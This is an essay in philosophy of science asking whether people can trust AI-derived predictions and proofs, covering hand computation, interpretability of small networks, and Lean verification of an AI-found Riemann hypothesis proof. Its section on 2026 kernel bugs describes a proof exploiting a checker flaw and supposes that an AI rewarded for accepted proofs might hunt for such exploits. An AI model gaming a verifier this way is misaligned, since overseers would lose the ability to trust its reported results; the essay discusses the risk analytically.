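The reply draws on a definition of computation that is older than the electronic computer. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) asked what a person can do when computing a number. At the time, a "computer" was someone who calculated for a living. This person writes symbols in the squares of a paper strip and can take in only a few at a glance. For example, a reader has to compare the digits one by one to tell whether two mentions of Theorem 157767733443477 refer to the same theorem. The person also has a limited number of "states of mind", and the current state and the symbols in view together determine the next step. Turing divided the work into the smallest steps he could imagine, such as changing one symbol or looking at a nearby square. He then described a machine that does the same work, with one internal setting for each state of mind.

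Turing argued that a machine can compute anything a person can compute by following rules. The defender needs the converse, that a person could in principle compute anything a digital computer can, which is easier to show. A digital computer follows a finite list of instructions for changing symbols, so a clerk with the same list, enough paper and enough time would reach the same answer. This includes neural networks, since their predictions are arithmetic.

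The strongest form of the reply is that any limit on how long a hand calculation can take seems arbitrary. Delaunay spent 20 years deriving the Moon's motion, and everyone counts that as deriving it by hand. If 20 years is acceptable, it is hard to say why 200 or 200,000 would not be, when the steps are of the same kind.

### How long would it take?

Suppose a clerk needs ten seconds for each multiplication and works 2,000 hours a year, and ignore the additions. One prediction would then take this long:

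| Network | One clerk | A hundred clerks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million multiplications | 14 working years | 7 weeks |
| 109 million multiplications | 150 working years | 18 months |
| 1 trillion multiplications | 1.4 million working years | 14,000 years |

The middle row roughly matches the orbit network of Vafa and colleagues, which has 109 million weights and needs about one multiplication per weight to predict a planet's next position. One person could calculate that position with Newton's law in less than a day.

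The clerks can share the work because the multiplications within a layer don't depend on one another, although they must finish each layer before starting the next. A real organisation of about this size, the Mathematical Tables Project, began in New York in 1938 as work relief for the unemployed and had about 450 human computers at its largest. They could have run the smallest of these networks in about a week and a half, but the largest would have taken them 3,000 years.

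### Which limits should count?

Humphreys argues that science depends on what people can do in practice. Humphreys accepts that arguments about what is possible in principle can show that some knowledge is out of reach. But these arguments idealise the people involved, and an idealisation that suits one purpose may not suit another. Humphreys compares this with economics, where researchers have moved from perfectly rational agents towards more realistic ones.

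Turing's definition contains an idealisation of this kind. It limits how many symbols the clerk can see at once, but not how long the clerk lives or how much paper there is. That suited Turing's purpose of proving that no general method can decide whether any given formula is provable, because if a clerk with unlimited time cannot do it, nobody can. But when the question is whether people can derive a prediction before they need it, the clerk's lifespan matters as much as the number of symbols the clerk can see at once.

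This answers the reply for AlphaFold, but it makes the objection depend on how much work the calculation takes. A hundred clerks could run a network of ten million multiplications. If engineers shrank a protein-predicting network to that size, it would pass Humphreys's test, and biologists would understand it no better than before. The better answer is that people may run a network by hand and still learn nothing about how it works.

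### De Prony's logarithms

In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony began a project to calculate about 200,000 logarithms to at least 14 decimal places, as a monument to the new metric system. Daston writes in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* that de Prony got the idea for organising it from Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, where each worker does one small part of the job. De Prony writes in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* that four or five excellent mathematicians did the analysis and worked out some fundamental numbers. Seven or eight calculators who also knew some analysis turned the formulas into instructions. Below them were 70 or 80 workers who knew only elementary arithmetic.

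The workers could produce logarithms by adding and subtracting because the gaps between the logarithms of consecutive numbers shrink slowly and steadily. To eight decimal places, the logarithm of 1,003 is 3.00130093. It is 0.00043321 more than the logarithm of 1,002, and this gap is 0.00000043 smaller than the one before. To find the logarithm of 1,004, a worker subtracts 0.00000043 from 0.00043321 to get the next gap, 0.00043278, then adds that to 3.00130093 to get 3.00173371. The worker can continue in this way, with occasional corrections from supervisors, without knowing what a logarithm is.

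De Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with "the most limited intelligence". The mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that a machine could do their work, and designed one.

The workers' ignorance was no reason to distrust the tables, because the people who wrote their instructions knew why the additions gave logarithms. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out that in Babbage's example, the mathematician in charge understood the whole calculation, even though each worker might not understand their own step. Knowing what the columns were also helped people find errors, because a worker's mistake would stop the gaps from shrinking steadily.

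The same division of labour came later to Britain's Nautical Almanac Office. Leslie Comrie, quoted by Daston, recalled that the superintendent used to tell one man to "do the Moon Transit", which meant calculating when the Moon crosses the meridian, and the man handed over the finished pages four or five months later. By the early 1930s six or seven people with machines shared the job and needed 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Preparation had grown to 20 or 30 per cent of the work. Comrie had to understand the calculation in more detail than before, although the people at the machines no longer needed to understand it.

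Clerks could do a neural network's arithmetic too, but nobody could fill the posts above them in the same way. Engineers can explain why the training program reduces errors and what each multiplication is. But de Prony's mathematicians could explain why 0.00000043 was the right number to subtract, and no one can give that kind of explanation for why the weights, which the training program set, predict a protein's shape. Nobody knows what pattern the intermediate numbers should follow either, so a clerk's mistake would be hard to notice unless a second clerk did the same sum.

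### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person finds the characters in the book by their shapes, copies the characters that the rules specify, and passes them back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person understands neither the questions nor the answers.

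Searle wanted to show that a computer does not understand language just because it runs the right program, and philosophers still argue about that. One common response is that the person and the rule book together understand Chinese. Someone who objects to machine-only theories needn't take sides, because both sides agree that the person alone does not understand it. If the rule book predicted the shapes of proteins, a biologist working in the room would not understand proteins any better, even if the room as a whole did understand them.

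Turing observed that a clerk doing a computation by hand can always stop, go away and forget all about the work, as long as he leaves a note on how to continue. Turing even supposed that the clerk does only one step at a sitting. The steps have to be simple enough to carry out without any grasp of the whole, because otherwise a machine could not do them. That is why a person can run any program, and why running it need not give the person any understanding.

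### A network one clerk could run in a day

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, has published some networks small enough to test this. The task for one family of networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network in the family takes two numbers and has ten weights. ARC's researchers worked out how it works and then wrote a perfect version themselves, which anyone can run.

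The network has two units. Suppose the numbers are 5 and then 3. The first unit takes the value 5, and the second takes −5, which becomes zero. At the next step, the first unit's new value is −5 + 0 + 3 = −2, which becomes zero, and the second unit's is 5 − 0 − 3 = 2. The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, or −2, and the score for the second position is the reverse, or 2. The second position wins, and 3 is the smaller number. Working through a couple of examples makes it clear that the network subtracts one number from the other and uses the sign to pick the smaller.

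A larger network in the same family takes ten numbers as input, has 16 units and 432 weights, and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Each answer takes 2,880 multiplications, which is eight hours' work for one clerk. In January 2026 ARC reported that its researchers had put substantial effort into this network and still did not fully understand it. They had worked out roughly what five of the units do. One of these keeps track of the largest number before the latest one. Most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to separate in this way. The largest network they more or less fully understood had 32 weights.

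ARC sets a high standard for full understanding. The researchers want to work out from the weights how often a network is right, by an argument that leaves no more coincidences unexplained than training can account for. They have not done this for the 432-weight network, nor have they met the easier goal of estimating its accuracy from the weights as efficiently as they could by testing it on random examples. People who took up ARC's challenge have since described more of this network, so it is probably not beyond human understanding. But they learned this by changing inputs, switching off units and looking for patterns, which is easier with a computer. A clerk who ran the network by hand once every working day for a year would have 250 answers, about a dozen of them wrong, and would probably not know why the network made those mistakes.

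### Didn't Balmer just run the steps too?

The defender can answer that people also used past formalisms without understanding why they worked. Balmer didn't know why his rule for hydrogen held. He put in a whole number and got out a wavelength, which sounds a lot like what the clerk does.

Balmer, unlike the clerk, could see how the answer depends on the input. In 1/λ = R(1/4 − 1/n²), the second term shrinks as n grows, so the lines must crowd together towards a limit where 1/λ = R/4, at about 365 nanometres. Anyone who knows the rule can see this without calculating any of the lines. A clerk who has spent a day on one list of numbers has to start again for the next, and can infer little about the second result from the first.

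The past cases were therefore reassuring because people could tell what each step contributed to the answer, not because they could carry out the steps. They could tell this even when they could not say why nature followed the rule, and it was this knowledge that let people who derived results by hand find errors and extend a theory to new cases. Like Balmer's rule, the calculation of the proton's mass meets this standard because physicists know what its parts are for, even though nobody could run it by hand. ARC's 432-weight network does not meet it, although one clerk could run the network in a day.

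The objection is stronger in this form because it no longer depends on how many clerks someone could hire. It is also easier to overcome, because researchers may find out what a network's parts do, as ARC did for the smallest networks.

### When is a model small enough to follow?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and go through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but points out that human abilities are limited enough to keep the range within several orders of magnitude, which presumably rules out a calculation that takes fourteen years.

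Lipton suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for one prediction, because the two can differ greatly. A decision tree, for example, asks a series of yes-or-no questions and then gives an answer. A tree 20 questions deep can have about a million endings, too many for anyone to take in, but any one prediction needs only 20 questions. On either version, simulatability depends on a model's size rather than its type, so a compact neural network can be easier to follow than a huge list of rules.

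Lipton treats decomposability, or whether each part of a model has an intuitive explanation, as a separate question. A model Lipton mentions in another context shows why readable parts are useful. It predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was true of the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A clerk who calculated a patient's risk by hand would notice nothing wrong, but a doctor who could see that asthma lowered the risk would realise that the model must not decide who gets treatment. Readable parts can also mislead. In a simple model of flu, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model includes age.

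Researchers still use the first criterion. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope (2026)* limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. But *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas (2020)*, which surveyed people about formulas, says there is no standard test for this criterion. Some of its survey questions asked for a formula's output, while others asked how the formula behaves as one variable changes over a range, which is closer to what Balmer could see in the hydrogen rule.

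### Opacity that patience cannot remove

The philosophers Florian Boge and Paul Grünke distinguish how opaque a process is from what makes it opaque, as Boge summarises in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*. To Humphreys's two levels, opacity and essential opacity, they add fundamental opacity, where no one, human or not, could know all the relevant elements of the process. One source of opacity is complexity, meaning that there is too much to go through. Another is the method itself, as when people leave it to a machine to find the patterns in data.

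More time and more clerks help only with complexity. Boge and Grünke imagine an extreme case, a demon borrowed from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace that can calculate vastly faster than any human. The demon could follow every step of a network's training and predictions, so neither is fundamentally opaque. Boge and Grünke suspect that even the demon might not know what the network had learned about the world, though they do not claim to have settled the question. In practice, complexity is also not the only problem. Boge notes that even in fairly small networks, it is not clear at first what the individual units are doing.

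Boge also denies that AI introduced any of these levels or was the first method to be opaque in itself. He thinks measuring instruments have long had a similar problem, because even their makers only partly understand how they work. If he is right, the 432-weight network is not opaque in an entirely new way. But that is a different defence from saying that a person could run it by hand.

In 2018 a group of physicists found out what one network had learned. The network sorted particle collisions by whether they had produced known particles or a new one. The physicists suspected that it was working out the masses of short-lived particles, as they would have done themselves. When they statistically removed the information about mass from the data, the network failed. They tested their idea without following the network's multiplications, though they had to know enough physics to suspect mass.

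## Can people trust a result that only machines can check?

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. A defender of machine-made results can therefore drop the claim that people could derive them and argue only that people can tell they are right. This defense is now very strong in mathematics, because small programs can check proofs of almost any length, but it is weaker for predictions about nature.

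### Freivalds's test

To get an entry in the product of two matrices A and B, one multiplies the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adds up the results. Each pairing of a row with a column gives one entry, so multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns this way takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the answer with about three million.

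Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), matrix B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and someone claims that their product AB is C, with the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). A checker can toss a coin for each column to get a random list r of ones and zeros, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare that with C times r. If r is (1, 1), then B times r is (2, 4), A times that is (10, 22), and C times r is also (10, 22). If C is the true product, the two results agree for every r.

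Now suppose the last entry of C is 13 instead of 12. There are four possible lists:

| r | A × (B × r) | Correct C × r | Wrong C × r | Error caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | No |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Yes |

Half the lists reveal the error, and for larger matrices at least half always do. Let D be the difference between C and the true product. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d in some column j. Pair the possible lists so that the two in each pair differ only in position j, where one has 0 and the other has 1. Multiplying D by each list in a pair gives two results that differ by d in the row containing that entry, so they can't both be zero there. At least one list in each pair therefore reveals the error, and a random list misses it at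 most half the time. The chance that 20 independently chosen random lists all miss it is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

This holds for any wrong answer, even one designed to deceive, provided it was fixed before the coin tosses. The person checking needs to know why the test works, which takes one paragraph of algebra to explain, but doesn't need to know where C came from. An opaque neural network could have produced it.

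### Three AI results from 2026

People can check some AI mathematics almost as easily. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about rules that use polynomials to turn a few numbers into the same number of new ones. For example, one rule turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and another polynomial rule undoes it by turning (u, v) into (u − v², v). The first rule has a Jacobian determinant of 1 everywhere, which means that it leaves areas unchanged. The conjecture was that whenever this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial rule undoes the original one.

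In 2026, people using Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample showing that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Checking it takes undergraduate algebra and calculus. One calculates the determinant and confirms that the rule sends two different points to the same place, so the starting point cannot be recovered. The mathematician Terence Tao, who wrote an explanation of the counterexample, noted that it is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

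Understanding the invariant subspace problem takes a specialist. The problem concerns a Hilbert space made up of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum, and the linear operations that turn one such list into another without stretching any list by more than a fixed factor. The question was whether every such operation maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one that contains only zero. For example, the operation that moves every number one place to the right and puts a zero at the front does this with the subspace of lists that start with zero, because the new lists also start with zero.

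In December 2026 a Claude model at Anthropic proved that the answer is no, by constructing an operation that keeps no such part within itself. The paper is five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026), so an expert can read all of it, and Anthropic's researchers did. Go Check Yourself ran a formal version of the proof through three checking programs and confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces (*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). The kind of space matters because mathematicians had known for decades that the answer is no in some more general spaces, so a proof about those would not have been new.

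Nobody has read through the third result. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines written in the proof assistant Lean. At ten seconds a line, one person would need nearly 24 working years to read them. Alpöge did not publish the prose version. He first said it ran to over 250,000 pages, a figure that still circulates, but later admitted he was joking. Landymore puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Macbeth recalls in *Proofs and the tools they use* that in 2023 the mathematician Alex Kontorovich described the prospect of an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines of incomprehensible code as the "Nightmare".

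### How a kernel checks a proof

A formal proof spells out every step from the axioms using the basic rules of logic. People could in theory check one by hand, as Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, but there are too many steps. Writing formal proofs used to be laborious too. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

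Every Lean proof has to pass the kernel, a small program that checks whether the proof is valid. In Lean, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. When a file applies this function to an input, the kernel checks that the input is a proof of P before accepting the result as a proof of Q. In other steps, the kernel replaces a term with its definition, or two expressions with a common simpler form. A person who knows the rules could check any one of these steps.

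The kernel checks a proof the way Freivalds's test checks a matrix, without regard to who or what produced it. But the kernel can't rely on a random sample, because one bad line can invalidate the whole proof, and someone who read 1,000 of the 17 million lines at random would have about one chance in 17,000 of finding it. Freivalds's test works because multiplying by r mixes every entry in a row into one sum, so an error anywhere in the row can affect the result. An ordinary proof has nothing similar, so the kernel has to check every line.

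### What the Lean and Mathlib communities verified

Mathematicians usually take months to check a major proof, but this one passed within a day, as Yates (2026) describes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it and explained what they had checked. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which hundreds of people have written and reviewed.)

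They began with the statement. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers. Its zeros, the values of s where it equals zero, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined. Under that definition, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Mathematicians have long known about the zeros at the negative even numbers. The definition excludes s = 1 because Lean has to give the function a value there even though it is infinite.

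Lean then compiled the source files, translating them into the basic steps that the kernel reads. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without an error. Dozens of other people compiled them and got the same exported proof. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, since a doctored library could have changed the definition of the zeta function. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't assume the Riemann hypothesis as an added axiom.

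The communities then confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is the one in Mathlib. Code can change what symbols mean, so a line that looks right to a reader might have a different meaning in the kernel. Nobody was going to search 17 million lines for such tricks, so somebody wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools compared this statement with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library and found that they were the same.

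Finally, several programs checked the proof itself. Two of them, nanoda and con-leche, worked from the exported file, which is plain data, so malicious code hidden in the source could not run. The file takes up about 62 gigabytes unpacked. Nanoda, which other programmers had written in a different language, accepted it after 28 minutes on a large computer, and con-leche took just over three minutes. A third checker, lean4lean, went through the compiled files one by one and accepted all 175,187, though five needed more steps than it normally allows. Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a proof of a false statement, provided that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

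Claude helped find the proof, and it wrote con-leche and the proof that con-leche is sound under close supervision from the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anyone suspicious of Claude's role can rely on nanoda and lean4lean, which existed earlier, or on the people who ran the checks separately. They can also download the exported proof and run a checker themselves, for which Sutherland recommends about 100 gigabytes of memory.

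### What people still had to judge

No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. But in Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though the kernel would reject any proof of it.

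A false statement like this does little harm because nobody can prove it, but a statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early attempt to formalise a theorem about prime numbers in another proof assistant. The definition of "prime" was wrong, and no number satisfied it. The program accepted the proof because anything is true of all the members of an empty set.

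Mathematicians guard against wrong definitions by testing them on cases whose answers they know. A definition of prime numbers, for example, should include 7 and exclude 8. DeDeo and Duede call this quasi-empirical, because passing many such tests makes a definition more credible without proving it is right. So even a formal proof depends on some evidence of the kind scientists use.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is among the easiest to judge, because it is short and many people use the definitions behind it. Others are much harder. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Another AI system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. That statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena says its writer had not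 met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most complicated ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it.

People also have to notice when a formal proof proves something other than the intended theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. *Prove2Me* (2026) suggests making this easier by settling in advance what people will review, namely the goal, the definitions it relies on and some milestones. AI agents can then fill in the rest as they like.

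### The kernel bugs of 2026

The kernel itself can be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that a certain simple procedure always leads from any positive whole number to 1. Lean accepted the disproof only because it exploited a bug in the kernel. A few days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes an account of the incident by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura.

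Using several checkers protects well against accidents, since two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake, but less well against someone who is trying to cheat. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), the checker nanoda did not share the kernel's bug but had a different one, and a single file could exploit both. An AI system rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof might have a reason to look for such files. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports seeing no AI agent try this without being asked, though AI models had become very good at finding the bugs.

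Breitner wanted a checker that had itself been proved sound. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that con-leche's soundness proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the compiler that translates it into machine instructions. Con-ron uses the same method in another programming language, so a compiler error would probably not affect both. The argument is only slightly circular, even though the official kernel checked con-leche's soundness proof. For a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis to pass, a bug in the official kernel would have to let through a false proof about con-leche, and con-leche, nanoda and lean4lean would all have to accept the false proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

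After all this, the Riemann proof is much less likely to contain a mistake than a proof that only people have checked, like Kempe's.

### Is an unreadable proof a proof?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, raise an objection separate from the risk of error. They argue that a proof has to be intelligible, so that mathematicians can grasp why the theorem is true, and shareable, so that they can pass the ideas on and build on them. For most of history nobody could prove a theorem without having such ideas. A readable proof also lets people believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word, because in principle each of them can check it alone. De Toffoli and Duede know that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, but they think mathematicians deal with these by discussing proofs in public, which requires understanding them.

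Some mathematicians who accept the result share the worry about authority. Benjamin Friedman believes theorems checked in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Its president said the rules predate AI and the institute had not decided whether to pay, according to Forshaw's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026).

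The charge that people must accept machine-checked proofs on authority seems overstated. A sceptic can learn the kernel's rules, write a checker and run it on the exported proof. Programmers have already written 36 checkers for Lean. The sceptic still relies on the computer to carry out the steps, but not on anyone's judgement about the proof. De Prony's mathematicians were in the same position, since they knew why the additions gave logarithms without doing them themselves.

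Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, give a philosophical version of this reply. They start from Burge's comparison of computers with memory. When mathematicians remember having proved a lemma, they rely on the earlier reasoning without first testing their memory. Duede and Davey think that people can rely on Appel and Haken's four-colour program in the same way, because the program does what its authors would have done and they understand its method. People can't rely on a trained neural network in this way, because nobody would know what method it was using. Even if it had never been wrong about whether a map needs more than four colours, its record would be the only reason to trust its answer. But if the network also writes a proof, and a checker that people understand accepts it, then people know the theorem, even if the proof is too long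 for anyone to read.

Duede co-wrote both this argument and the objection. The two are compatible, since one is about knowing that a theorem is true and the other is about what else a proof should provide. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) separate these concerns even more sharply in *Epistemic Value of Proof*, arguing that being formalisable is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be valuable to mathematicians.

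The distinction already comes up in human mathematics. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a proof about which he still had small doubts. A presentation by Lean (2026) describes how Johan Commelin's team verified the proof, made minor corrections and simplified it, without fully understanding it. Scholze found Lean helpful for following the argument. But in this case a person had the ideas before the computer checked them.

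For many purposes, knowing that the theorem is true is enough. Yates points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". One of these, which Lowell Schoenfeld published in 1976, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate called the logarithmic integral. For any x of at least 2,657, the difference is less than

√x × ln x / (8π)

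where ln is the natural logarithm. There are 78,498 primes below a million. The estimate is about 78,628, which is 130 too high, and the formula allows a difference of up to about 550. Anyone with a calculator can use this limit for numbers so large that nobody will ever count the primes below them. They need to know what the theorem says, but not how Claude proved it.

In practice, people can't go through the proof or check it by hand, but they can easily apply the theorem because it states exactly where it holds. The library also proves the matching statement for the Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function, but a mathematician who wants to know whether the same approach would work for more distant relatives has to find out what the approach is. Clairaut could use what he had learned from the Moon on a comet, but so far nobody can reuse the method of the Riemann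 proof in this way. De Toffoli and Duede are right that this is a real loss, but it is no reason to doubt the theorem.

### Nature has no kernel

Cutts (2026) writes in *AI is turning math into a science* that until recently, mathematicians were both the telescope and the astronomer. AI has begun to separate the two roles. However, a machine-made scientific theory may not be able to earn trust in the same way as the Riemann proof.

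Part of the argument does carry over, because people can check a forecast against what happens without following its derivation. Someone can compare a weather network's prediction with a barometer reading without working through the network's arithmetic, just as someone can use Freivalds's test to check a matrix product without multiplying the matrices together.

Random sampling carries over too, for a fixed list of predictions. Suppose biologists drew 300 structures at random from AlphaFold's database, determined each one by experiment and found that all 300 predictions were accurate. If 1 per cent or more of the database were wrong, they would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a run, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. A few hundred experiments could therefore say a good deal about more than 260 million predictions. (In practice some proteins are much harder to study than others,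 and leaving those out would spoil the sample.)

But the 300 successes would be little evidence about a protein that differs from everything in the database, such as an enzyme whose binding pocket somebody has just altered. Sampling supports a conclusion only about the collection sampled. Freivalds's test works for any matrix, because it chooses the list r at random, not the matrix. People can't check weather forecasts or protein predictions with a random test that has at least an even chance of exposing any error. They have to test the cases they can get, and errors may be concentrated in the others. For example, a weather network trained without the strongest storms forecast them to be much weaker than they were.

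A theorem includes the conditions under which it holds. Schoenfeld's limit holds for every x from 2,657 upwards, however unusual. A weather network has no such list of conditions, and its past successes don't supply one. Burge imagined a mathematical genius whose reasoning nobody else could follow. If the genius were nearly always right, people would have good evidence for the next claim, but it would be the ordinary evidence of a track record. An opaque predictor is in the same position, except that no proof-checker can check its forecasts, because forecasts don't come with proofs.

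People can turn a scientific theory into axioms and have a kernel check what follows from them, and for some theories they already do. In September 2026 OpenAI released a formal proof that under certain smooth forces, the standard equations of fluid flow can lead to infinite speeds. The kernel confirmed that this follows from the equations, but it couldn't confirm that water obeys them. At small enough scales water doesn't, because the equations treat it as continuous and it consists of molecules. People know this from experiments, and checking the proof couldn't have revealed it.

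The defender can rightly reply that nothing guarantees a human theory will hold in new conditions either. Newton's law had succeeded for more than a century before astronomers found that it didn't quite fit Mercury, so the difference between Newton's law and a neural network is one of degree. But with Mercury, astronomers could work out that the law was at fault and not their calculation. With an opaque network, people often have only the forecast and the record of earlier ones. They can test the next forecast too, but for a storm stronger than any on record, they get the result after they have had to decide whether to evacuate.

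## Is relying on an AI theory like relying on an expert or an instrument?

A defender of the precedent argument can say that people have always depended on predictions they couldn't derive, so depending on an AI system changes little. Officials who decide whether to evacuate a coast, like most scientists who use weather forecasts, trust meteorologists and barometers without deriving the forecasts themselves. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, suggests that people's relationship to some opaque AI systems may be much like a layperson's relationship to an expert. This comparison works fairly well for a single user but less well for science as a whole, because someone who trusts an expert normally assumes that the expert has reasons other experts could examine.

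### Hardwig on depending on other people

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig pointed out that he believed many things for which he had no evidence himself. The paper started a long discussion of how such beliefs can be reasonable. Suppose a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true, and the physicist can't follow the proof. The physicist still has reasons to believe the theorem, since the mathematician has a good reputation and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof, but these are only reasons to think that someone else has a good reason to believe it.

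Members of a research team depend on one another in the same way, and often no member could vouch for the whole result. Hardwig thought that either only the group knows the result, or a person can know it while colleagues hold part of the justification.

This helps the defender, but Hardwig added that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with "someone who possesses the necessary evidence". The physicist can rely on the mathematician because the mathematician has a proof. If the mathematician had only heard about the theorem from a colleague, who had heard about it from another, and nobody in the chain had a proof, none of them would know it was true.

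### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that AI breaks this kind of chain. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Scientists depend on work that they don't have the expertise to check.
2. This is acceptable only if they can trust the people responsible for the work.
3. When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they trust the people who designed and built it, who do understand it.
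4. Nobody fully understands an opaque AI system, including its developers.
5. So scientists who depend on such a system have nobody to trust in the way that science requires.

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust, which can be betrayed, from mere reliance, which can only be disappointed. A scientist has grounds to feel betrayed by a colleague who invents data, but a climber has none to feel betrayed by a rope that breaks. Scientists also have to trust one another's judgement about which kinds of error are worse. A network that sorts medical images may in effect treat some errors as worse than others, in ways that nobody can describe.

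Koskinen concludes only that philosophers have no good account of why scientists' reliance on AI is acceptable, not that scientists should stop using it. The argument doesn't apply to systems that only suggest ideas, if people then test those ideas by other means.

Koskinen's argument is close to the objection about past formalisms. Sailors didn't need to know how Mayer had derived his lunar tables, as long as Mayer did. Both arguments require somebody to be able to do the derivation. But Koskinen also requires that person to be honest, since someone could derive a prediction correctly and then lie about it.

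Koskinen may also ask for too much understanding. If people must be able to follow everything that bears on a result, the calculation of the proton's mass fails too. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, suggests a more workable standard, which accepts a calculation too long to check if people know and can justify the principles behind it. The physicists who calculated the proton's mass met this standard, but AlphaFold's engineers can't meet it for the principles its weights encode. With this change, Koskinen's argument still applies to AlphaFold but not to ordinary simulations.

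### Telescopes and litmus paper

The claim that somebody always understood the instruments is historically doubtful. Duede gives two counterexamples. People used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone had a modern theory of acidity. Astronomers in the early seventeenth century couldn't explain how their lenses magnified, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes. These may be better precedents for the defender than Bohr's formula, because people could at least calculate with Bohr's formula.

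Duede argues that it was reasonable to use such instruments because a physical process connects them to whatever they measure. The mercury in a thermometer expands when the water around it gets warmer, whether or not anyone knows why. Once people have found the conditions in which a thermometer behaves consistently, they can rely on it there. A neural network runs on a physical computer, but its output is the value of a mathematical function, and no law of nature ties that value to the thing it is about. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's structure without any physical contact with the protein.

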